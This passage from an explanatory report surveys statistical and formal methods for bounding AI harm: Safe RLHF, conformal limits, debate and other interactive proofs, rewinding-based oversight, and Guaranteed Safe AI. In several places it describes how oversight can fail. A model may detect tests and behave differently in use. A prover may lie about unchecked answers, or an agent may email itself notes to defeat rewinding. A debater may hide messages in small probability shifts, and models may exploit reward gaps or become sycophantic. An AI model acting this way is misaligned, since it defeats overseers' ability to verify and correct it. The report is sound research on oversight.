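Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts that produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators' ratings imply that they would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

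This is a large improvement, but the method does not guarantee a rate close to the measured 2.45% on other prompts. In the last two rounds, the cost models also misjudged whether about 15% of test answers were safe or harmful.

### Accepting a model only if it passes a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test at the end. They keep some prompts out of training, collect the trained model's answers to them, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

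U = m + t × s / √n

Here m is the average cost of the n answers, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.28 for 90%). If U is at most zero, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 answers, U is about −0.01 and the model passes. With 1,000 answers, U is about +0.03 and the same model fails, because the smaller sample makes the estimate of the average too uncertain.

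The algorithm can return a model that breaks the limit only if U is lower than the true average cost, which happens at most 10% of the time at 90% confidence. The formula assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the same bound so that a model is likely to pass.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this would support a failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised maximum of 10%. But the trials resampled the same data. Every model also passed the test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad one. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits, with one run each. Their algorithm met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two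 strictest.

The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score. As with Safe RLHF, this means it doesn't cover harm that the cost model fails to recognise, and it doesn't limit the share of harmful answers.

### How many samples a small risk needs

A company can directly estimate an upper limit on the share of harmful outputs by having raters check a random sample. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, the chance that n random outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If raters find no harm in 299 random outputs, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all outputs are harmful.

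Checking 299 outputs at two minutes each takes about ten hours. But a 1% limit allows 30 harmful payments among the 3,000 invoices the agent handles each month. To support a limit of one in a million with the same confidence, raters would have to check about 3 million outputs and find no harm. Checking them would take one person about 50 working years, and the agent would take 83 years to handle that many invoices.

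Raters' mistakes weaken the result. If they miss 30% of harms, the measured rate is only 70% of the true rate, so a limit of 1% on the harm they notice becomes a limit of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4%, on all harm. This correction works only if the company knows how often raters miss harm. If raters never recognise a certain kind of forged email, they will miss it however large the sample is.

Repeating the 299-sample test also weakens it. A model that is harmful exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If a company tests 20 such models, each on a new set of samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to require 594 harmless outputs from each model.

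### Conformal limits

Conformal methods use a sample of cases with known outcomes to decide how cautious a system must be to keep average harm below a chosen level. *CORA* (2026) applies one to agents that operate phone apps. The system gives each proposed action a risk score and carries out the action on its own only if the score is at or below a threshold. It picks the highest threshold for which

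(harmful actions allowed in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the sample size and α is the limit. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

With this formula, 99 harmless past actions are enough to support a limit of 1%, compared with 299 for the earlier test. The formula requires fewer because its limit holds only on average over all the samples a company might have drawn. A company with an unlucky sample could have a harm rate above 1%, and the formula gives no confidence level for that company's particular threshold.

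The limit is also on harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the threshold blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful on average.

A system can always reduce its error rate by declining more cases, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum share it must decline to meet a given limit. If the system errs on a share μ of all cases and its error rate on the cases it answers must not exceed α, it must decline at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all cases. A 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate when picking out names from text, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit.

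Suppose a system gets 24 of 100 cases wrong. Even if it declined only cases it had got wrong, declining 15 would leave 9 errors in 85 cases, or 10.6%, so it would have to decline 16 to meet the limit. Real confidence scores are worse at finding errors, so real systems have to decline more. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, and at strict limits the best method could certify only 80.

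#### Limiting how far training may go

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal limit to decide how far a newly trained model may depart from an older one with an acceptable record. The method caps the new model's probability of each action at β times the old model's probability, then rescales the capped probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the old invoice agent gives suppliers a cautious reply 90% of the time and promises a payment date 10% of the time. After training, it promises a date 80% of the time. If 20% of those promises are false, and no other reply does harm, the old agent does harm in 2% of its replies and the new one in 16%. At β = 2, the cap makes both replies equally likely, and harm falls to 10%. To reduce harm to 5%, the company needs β = 2/3, at which the agent promises a date in 25% of its replies.

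The company can estimate these rates from the old agent's records, without using the new agent, by giving more weight to actions that the capped agent would take more often. The method starts with a very small β and raises it until the estimated harm, plus an allowance for uncertainty, would exceed the limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of designing biological molecules, using a language model with 14 million parameters. Without a limit, the share of invalid designs soon rose above 80%. The method controlled that share, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits that loose would be useless for payments. The exact weights in the theorem also required too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not strictly cover.

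### When use differs from the test

All these statistical limits assume that the cases in use resemble those in the sample. Suppose the agent pays 10% of forged invoices, and one invoice in 1,000 is forged when the company tests it. The rate of fraudulent payments is 0.01% of all invoices. If criminals notice the weakness and forgeries rise to one invoice in five, the rate increases to 2%, although the agent has not changed.

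Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to others where the model's error rate was above the limit. The error rate still exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help at any of the seven step sizes tested. A monitor given the correct answer to every case did better because it certified none of the 16.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that adjustment can keep a system within a long-run limit even if cases change. The system must observe the harm it causes and have a safe action to fall back on. They consider it less suited to rare catastrophes.

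A model that detects tests breaks the assumption in a worse way, because it behaves differently outside tests even if the invoices stay the same. A sample of 3 million test outputs would then give a very precise estimate of how the model behaves during tests, but not of how it behaves in use.

### Mixing in rewards from automatic checks

Part of the reward in training can come from a program, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. The simplest mixture is a sum:

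total reward = raters' score + v × check

The check covers what a program can decide, such as whether a proof is valid. It is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, and v is its weight. The raters' score, which usually comes from a reward model, covers the rest, such as whether the result is useful.

Suppose a model is learning to write payment programs, and the specification says only that payments must never exceed an order's total. A valid proof that a program meets the specification earns 10 points. Early in training, the model's useful programs have valid proofs 60% of the time, and raters give them 4 points each, for an average total of 10. A program that never pays anyone always has a valid proof, and raters give it 1 point, for a total of 11. Training therefore pushes the model towards the useless program before it learns to prove the useful ones.

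The developer could count the raters' score only when the check passes and give no points for the check itself. The useful programs would then average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, and the useless program would get 1. But if the model could prove only a fifth of its useful programs, they would average 0.8, and the useless program would again score higher. A specification that also required payment for delivered goods would fix the problem, because the useless program would fail the check.

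There is evidence that models learn to exploit gaps in automatic rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing the two simplest tests, people accepted far more of its wrong programs after training.

The evidence that models neglect one part of a mixture comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared an adjustable weight on harm, λ, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight. OpenAI believes something similar happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o when it added a reward based on users' ratings. None of these experiments combined a proof checker with raters, so they don't show how large either problem would be in that mixture.

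Rewarding a model for passing a check also doesn't guarantee that its later outputs will pass. After training, 2% of its programs might still lack valid proofs. The company can run the same checker on every new program and reject those that fail, which makes a valid proof a requirement rather than just an incentive. It can't use the raters' score this way, because a high score from a reward model doesn't prove that a program is useful.

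### Preferences within a formal rule

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) propose a way to learn preferences without letting them override safety rules. They point out that drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, which is illegal. They write the traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Each drive gets a margin for each part of a rule, positive if it obeys that part and negative if it breaks it.

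Suppose a car near a pedestrian must stay at least 2 metres away and drive below 30 km/h. The method multiplies a drive's margin on each requirement by a positive weight, then uses the smaller result as the score because the drive has to satisfy both requirements. It learns the weights from people's choices.

| Drive | Closest distance | Top speed | Margins | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
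|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | 29 km/h | 3 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 m | 26 km/h | 1 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 m | 24 km/h | −0.5 and 6 | −0.5 | −1 |

If a passenger prefers B, the slower drive, to A, weights of 2 and 1 express that preference. However many people say they prefer C, no positive weights can raise it above A or B, because a negative margin multiplied by a positive number stays negative.

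In a pilot study, eight people compared rule-abiding simulated drives at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The method matched their preferences about as well as existing methods did, and it avoided the unsafe choices that those methods usually led to. Eight people are too few to show how well it captures drivers' preferences in general, but the safety result does not depend on the sample because it follows from the arithmetic.

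The original method searched for weights by random sampling or small adjustments, which can miss the best ones. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) take logarithms to turn the products into sums, so that a standard solver can find the weights that satisfy the most comparisons. They also extend the method to rankings and demonstrations and test it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

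The proof covers only how the method ranks drives. To guarantee how a real car behaves, engineers must build a controller from the weighted rule and an accurate model of the car, as they must for a shield. Even so, the guarantee is of a different kind from the statistical ones:

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit during training | Average harm score | No guarantee for the finished model |
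| Test on held-out prompts | Average harm score | With stated confidence, on prompts like those tested |
| Raters find no harm in a random sample | Share of harmful outputs | With stated confidence, for the harm raters notice in similar cases |
| Conformal threshold | Expected rate of harm | On average, in cases like the sample |
| Automatic check on every output | Outputs that fail the check | Every output, for what the check covers |
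| Preferences within a formal rule | Ranking of unsafe above safe behaviour | Every behaviour the rule can describe |

If people's preferences cannot override a rule, they also cannot correct its mistakes. Suppose a rule forbids crossing a solid line but doesn't mention cyclists, and people prefer a drive that crosses the line to avoid a fallen cyclist. The method would still rank that drive below one that stayed in its lane and hit the cyclist. Developers should therefore examine the preferences that no weights can satisfy, because some may reveal a fault in the rule.

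## Interactive proofs in which a person answers only a few questions

Suppose the company wants to know whether its invoice agent was fair to suppliers last year. The agent sent them 36,000 emails, and only a person can judge whether an email is fair. Another AI system could predict a person's judgment of each email and work out from those predictions whether the agent was fair, but the company has no more reason to trust that system than to trust the agent.

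In an interactive proof, a powerful party, the prover, makes a claim, and a weaker party, the verifier, questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

In interactive proofs for AI safety, the AI systems are the provers. A mathematical proof establishes that the procedure is sound, and a person uses judgement to supply the facts that no program can calculate. The theory models this person as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are unknown.

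Researchers now have procedures that check a conclusion based on millions of judgements by asking a person for only a few dozen of them, even if no AI system involved is honest. These procedures work only if a sizeable share of the judgements would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Many safety questions don't meet this condition, because the answer can depend on a single piece of evidence, such as a forged email.

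### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides who won. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that all 36,000 emails were fair. The critic replies that this is false for March, then narrows the objection to 14 March, then to one email, and the person reads only that email. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds narrow a million emails to one.

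A single argument with no reply is enough for some questions. An AI system can show that some seating plan keeps every pair of enemies apart just by producing the plan. Showing that no such plan exists is much harder, and a critic helps with that. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain the general structure in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. As in chess, the proposer has a winning strategy if it has a first move that leaves it a good next move whatever the critic replies, and so on to the end. In a well-designed debate, the proposer has such a strategy exactly when its answer is correct, and the judge only has to assess the final position.

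"AI safety via debate" (2018) proved that a judge limited to quick calculations can use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

### Flaws that the critic cannot find

Real debaters have limited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument with a flaw that its opponent has no efficient way to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

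Suppose the proposer claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The critic runs a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The proposer splits its claim into ten parts, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one part is false but has to guess which. If one part in ten is false in every round, the critic has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row. A judge who doesn't understand the test sees only that the critic keeps failing to find an error, which would also happen if the claim were true.

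Doubly-efficient debate, from 2024, avoids the problem for a limited class of tasks. The proposer writes out an entire calculation, including the answer it expects from a person wherever the calculation needs one. An honest critic does the same calculation and points to the first line where its version differs, and the person checks only that line. The critic can therefore always locate an error, but both systems must be able to carry out the whole calculation from instructions fixed in advance.

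People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version has the proposer state the probability that a person would say yes. If the critic objects, the judge estimates that probability by asking repeatedly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the rule for how many answers this takes:

r = 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150K rounded up

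K measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final result. The number of answers to one disputed question, r, does not grow with the length of the calculation, but it is about 20 million even at K = 1. Constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary, but "few questions" in this theory may still mean only that the number of answers grows slowly.

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, covers tasks that the debaters can only break down step by step. The critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to locate the flaw. A critic that knows one part in ten is false, without knowing which, can give each part a 90% chance. The method needs a stable breakdown, in which small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the method's guarantee holds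 only on average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy may depend on the proposer's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues' own protocol, from October 2026, removes both limitations for the same class of tasks. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper, and the debate continues on the paper it picks.

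If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to make the claim false, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the proposer then loses. Splitting the argument into 99 parts at each of three levels produces about 970,000 final questions, but a person answers only one in each run of the debate. Each run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs catch it with 95% probability.

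Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same breakdown unless it uses some knowledge of how people judge, rather than treating human judgement purely as an oracle.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments with language models have used much simpler debates than these. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises the main experiments, from 2023 and 2024. Human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

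Debate may add less in practice than it did in those experiments, because the models they used are now old and few companies would use an adviser that was wrong half the time. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, showing raters two opposing arguments did not improve their accuracy.

A 2020 experiment is more relevant to the theory because each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Debate protocols that end with a person judging one small piece out of context could have the same problem.

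### Why the proof has to work for any oracle

Debate requires one of the two AI systems to be truthful. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover, with no truthful opponent, can convince a weak verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. Its proof rewrites every step of the calculation as algebra, which requires knowing exactly how each step works. The proof therefore doesn't cover calculations that rely on human judgment, such as a person's sense of what is fair, because nobody knows exactly how that judgment works.

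A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever function the oracle computes. The 2018 debate theorem has this property, unlike the 1992 theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers the property essential. Without it, a guarantee might not hold for people's judgements, because they don't follow a known formula.

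No single-prover procedure can relativize for every calculation. Suppose the question is whether the number of unfair emails is odd. One wrong answer among the 36,000 reverses the conclusion, and if the answers follow no pattern, the verifier can rule out an error only by checking them all. In a debate, a truthful critic would point out the wrong answer.

This shows how much debate depends on the truthful critic. Chen and colleagues list three conditions that debate assumes: the two systems have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. The third condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If both debaters are copies of one model, they might also share a reason to prefer the false conclusion.

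### Random checks without a truthful AI

Chen and colleagues restrict the calculation instead of relying on a truthful critic. They call a calculation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers cannot change its conclusion.

Suppose the company calls the agent fair if at least 90% of its emails were fair, and an AI system reports that 95% were. If fewer than 90% were actually fair, more than 5% of the system's answers must be wrong. A person checks the system's answers for 60 emails picked at random. The chance that none of those answers is wrong is then at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the person has at least a 95% chance of catching the false conclusion. Sixty checks would also be enough for 36 million emails. If the conclusion could be false with only 1% of the answers wrong, the person would need 299 checks, the same number as for a 1% limit on harmful outputs.

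In this simple case, the company could estimate the share of fair emails from the sample without the AI system. The procedure becomes useful when the calculation does more with the answers, such as using the early ones to decide which suppliers to examine next and then comparing how long those suppliers waited to be paid.

The AI system must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the person will check. Otherwise it could answer those 60 honestly and lie about the rest. One of Chen and colleagues' procedures prevents this with cryptography:

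1. The AI system does the whole calculation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a hash, a short code calculated from the record. It cannot in practice find a different record with the same hash.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the system reveals them with evidence that they match the hash.
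4. A person answers the same questions. If any answer differs, the verifier rejects the claim.

For ε = 5%, this means 40 questions, and a false conclusion goes undetected about 13% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the prover has too little computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues give another version that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier must do more work and ask more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

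Another procedure needs only one question and no robustness, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, such as x³ + 2x. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a false one. Mathematicians can convert a database into this form. It is hard to see how a person could serve as such an oracle, though, because the random point will almost never correspond to a question anyone could ask in English.

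### Rewinding the AI

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which a company can do to an AI system but not to a person. The company saves the system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The system has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.

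In this procedure, the AI system uses an error-correcting code to turn the record of its calculation into a longer text, which it keeps in memory. The code ensures that different records produce texts that differ in many places. To read a symbol, the verifier restores the system to its state when the text was fixed and asks for that symbol alone. With a small number of symbols, the verifier can check that the recorded answers lead to the conclusion and can recover a few random questions and answers to compare with the oracle's.

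Guan and colleagues prove that this works for robust calculations even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier has to process a description of the calculation once. After that, its work on each case depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The number of oracle questions depends only on ε and the error the company will accept.

#### The digit experiment

The team tested the procedure with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and predicts which digit it is. It is right for 59.4% of random selections. In each calculation, the team gave it many selections from one image to determine whether most of the classifier's predictions favoured a particular digit. The team used 50 images, and slightly fewer at the two largest sizes.

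| Classifier guesses in the calculation | Guesses the verifier checked (median) | Verifier's time relative to direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times |

Across all sizes, the median number of checks stayed between 74 and 80, and the risk of accepting a false conclusion was below one in a trillion. At two minutes a question, a person would need more than 1,000 working years to answer 67 million questions and less than three hours to answer 80. The verifier was slower than direct calculation at the smaller sizes because the direct method only looked up stored guesses, which takes almost no time. If a person were the oracle, the number of questions would matter far more. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation at the largest sizes.

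So few checks were needed because the calculations were very robust. In the median case, about 31% of the guesses had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If 5% were enough, the same level of certainty would take about 555 checks. The team had selected the images for robustness, and it acknowledges that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many guesses without a prover. The reported runs used honest provers, so they did not test the protection against a dishonest one, which rests on the proof.

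#### Memory outside the saved state

The proof fails if the AI system can store anything that the verifier doesn't rewind. The invoice agent could email itself a note after each question, then read the notes after each restoration to see what the verifier had already asked. The company would have to cut the agent off from its inbox, shared files and other agents during questioning. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the system uses.

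Guan and colleagues point out that rewinding requires the verifier to control the prover's machine. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't control that machine, so it would have to trust the provider to restore the state properly. The analysis also leaves out the work of saving and restoring, although each restoration of a large model means copying its state.

### When one fact decides

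Suppose the company asks whether any of this month's 3,000 payments went to a thief. If exactly one did, the AI system can wrongly conclude that none did by getting one answer wrong and the other 2,999 right. A small random sample would almost certainly miss that payment. The calculation is not robust, so the procedures that don't rely on a truthful AI take no less work than checking every payment.

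Chen and colleagues suggest making calculations robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips, but it doesn't help here. If three people judge each of the 3,000 payments, a false conclusion needs two wrong answers out of 9,000, a smaller share than the one out of 3,000 needed with a single judge.

Li and colleagues consider it natural to distrust an argument that depends on every fuzzy judgement being right. That is reasonable for a claim about the published literature, but less so for the forged chair invoice, where one letter in an email address could reveal the forgery. An argument this sensitive can still be right, but under their protocol the proposer would lose unless it found a more stable one.

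Debate with a truthful critic could easily catch the stolen payment, because the critic would only have to point to it. The company therefore doesn't need a truthful AI when it asks about general conduct, but it may still need one, or a person who checks everything, when it looks for a rare catastrophe.

### People who make mistakes

Most of this theory treats the person's answers as correct by definition. Guan and colleagues also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of what it has answered before. A clerk who is tired by the fiftieth email may violate this assumption by answering a question differently than they would have at the start.

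Zhang and colleagues' model allows for human mistakes. Each passed check is evidence for the claim, but each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a person wrongly disagrees with a correct answer 2% of the time. An honest AI system would then pass all 60 checks only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰), so a rule that rejects the claim after one disagreement would usually reject an honest system's claim.

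A more tolerant rule can fix this if the mistakes are independent. With 400 checks and a person who errs 2% of the time, an honest system would produce about 8 disagreements. A system that gets 5% of its answers wrong would produce about 27. If the company rejects a claim after more than 16 disagreements, it makes the wrong decision less than 2% of the time in either case. The rule does not help if the person and the AI system get the same answers wrong.

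Zhang and colleagues derived guarantees from whatever error rates a company can establish, but did not measure those rates in people. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier on difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

A judge's wrong verdicts may do more damage if developers use debate to train a model. Lechner and colleagues analysed debates in which the debaters must learn how the judge decides. They constructed problems that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels eventually cause only slightly more than k mistakes.

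Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters cannot learn at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A proof that honesty wins the game therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest debaters. The problems are constructed examples, so they don't show how often training on real questions would fail.

### Correct verdicts that still mislead

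A debater can also influence the judge without affecting the verdict. In a dispute over one payment, it could choose true facts that make the supplier seem unreliable. The clerk would decide the dispute correctly but might then distrust the supplier's next invoice.

Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate. The judge overrules a stated probability only if it appears to be wrong by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 when K = 1. A debater can shift its stated probabilities by less than that without losing, and use the pattern of shifts to convey information the debate was not supposed to cover. The amount of information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift.

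As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the critic compare the proposer's figures with the oracle's over many rounds, so that it can detect small, persistent shifts. This requires more work from the verifier and limits the strategy they studied, but the debate may still convey other information.

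## Designs that use all three approaches together

In the interactive proofs, people check claims about what an AI system has already done. Some researchers propose larger designs that determine beforehand what a system may do. In these designs, AI systems do most of the work, including writing proofs that their own plans are safe. People decide what the proofs must show, and a small program checks them.

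The parts of these designs that deal with software now work. The complete design, for an advanced AI system that acts in the wider world, is still only a proposal, and the best-funded attempt described here has shifted to computer security.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of designs Guaranteed Safe AI. A system belongs to this family if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model.

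The payment gate needs almost no world model, because its rule concerns only the payments the agent requests. Suppose the company also wants to be sure it can pay its staff. It has £50,000 in the bank, owes £20,000 in wages on Friday and expects £30,000 from a customer. The agent proposes to pay suppliers £45,000 today. If the world model gives the customer a 90% chance of paying by Friday, this plan has a 10% chance of leaving the company £15,000 short. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of a shortfall, so the verifier rejects the plan. The agent then proposes to pay £28,000 today and the rest once the customer has paid. That leaves £2,000 after wages even if the customer pays nothing, so the verifier accepts it.

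The second plan doesn't depend on the 90% figure. A more cautious world model, which would be less precise but also less likely to be wrong, could include only the assumption that the customer will pay between nothing and £30,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, by listing what a person might do without giving probabilities and requiring the verifier to check the plan against every listed action.

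They also rank the ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the rule holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | No specification | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
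| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that adapts its attacks to the system's responses | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Human feedback and AI judges both appear on the specification scale. At level 1, people judge safety by intuition, and at level 2, an AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Both rank as weak substitutes for a formal rule, but higher levels still depend on them. At level 4, the rule is written in logic, but a neural network determines what some of the rule's terms refer to, much as a language model established the facts for FormalJudge. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the rule and people audit every part.

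Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testing comes with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have covered. At level 9, the verifier proves a limit on the chance of failure. A formal proof needs only level 9, because people don't have to read the proof. But a high level in one part cannot make up for a low level in another. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1), even a perfect proof shows only that the plan is safe in the simulator.

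#### Checking the model while the system runs

The guarantee depends on assumptions in the model that the proof doesn't test, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking them by monitoring the system in use. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup system takes over. For a self-driving car, the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop, since switching off the controls in traffic would be dangerous.

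They also give a simple calculation of how much a model's errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.1%, this is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. One response is to approve a plan for a short period and require a new proof before the system continues. If the proof doesn't arrive in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This works only if the system can always reach a safe mode. The water-tank shield ensured this by blocking any command that would leave the pump with no safe next step.

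### A limit on harm when the right model is unknown

Sometimes several world models fit the evidence. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay into the supplier's new bank account. Under one theory, which the evidence makes 95% likely, such changes are nearly always genuine and the payment has a 1% chance of going to a thief. Under another, which is 5% likely, a criminal is imitating this supplier and the chance is 60%. The average risk is

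0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

If the company accepts risks of up to 5%, a predictor that uses the average will allow the payment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has proposed with colleagues that a more cautious predictor should guard an AI system. In this example, a cautious predictor would use the worst theory that is still plausible. If it treats every theory with a probability of at least 1% as plausible, it estimates the risk at 60% and blocks the payment. The real risk is at most 60% if the true theory is among those it treats as plausible.

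The average alone gives a much weaker limit. One of its terms is the true theory's probability, w, multiplied by the true risk, h, and the other terms cannot be negative, so h is at most the average divided by w. If the true theory is the one with a 5% probability, this limit is 3.95 / 5, or 79%.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each theory given the evidence, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is usually too hard for computers. They expect neural networks to approximate it, with an error that shrinks as training continues. This long-run expectation doesn't establish how large the error will be when the system is used. They also suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss of meaning, so that people can inspect them.

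The limit fails if the true theory is missing. If every theory assumes that fraud comes from outside the company, the predictor will assign a low risk to a payment that an employee plans to steal. Adding theories reduces this danger but makes the predictor less useful, because with enough pessimistic theories it would block almost every payment. Someone still has to define harm before the predictor can estimate its probability.

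### Safeguarded AI as first planned

Safeguarded AI was an attempt to build a system of this kind. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds research, and has a budget of £59 million. ARIA's original outline divided the work between people, AI systems and proofs. For a power grid, it would go roughly like this:

1. Experts on the grid write a mathematical model of it with the help of advanced AI, and state what counts as safe.
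2. An AI system produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, together with a certificate that the policy meets the specification.
3. A program checks the certificate against the model.
4. A gatekeeper allows the policy to control the real grid only if the certificate is valid.

The specification for a power grid cannot simply forbid blackouts, because some will happen whatever the AI system does. Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If a storm would cause a blackout in 3% of cases without the AI system, the specification might require that the system not raise the probability above 3%.

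ARIA intended to give the machine-learning work to a single large research effort. It also wanted AI systems that could estimate probabilities within a world model, such as the chance that a power line fails during a storm.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine other teams were to find uses for the result. One Oxford project was about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Its researchers said that a lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from using a promising kind of AI for this. Another Oxford project, on AI that manages business processes, is closer to the invoice agent. Its researchers planned to check such systems against safety benchmarks, using probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification tool.

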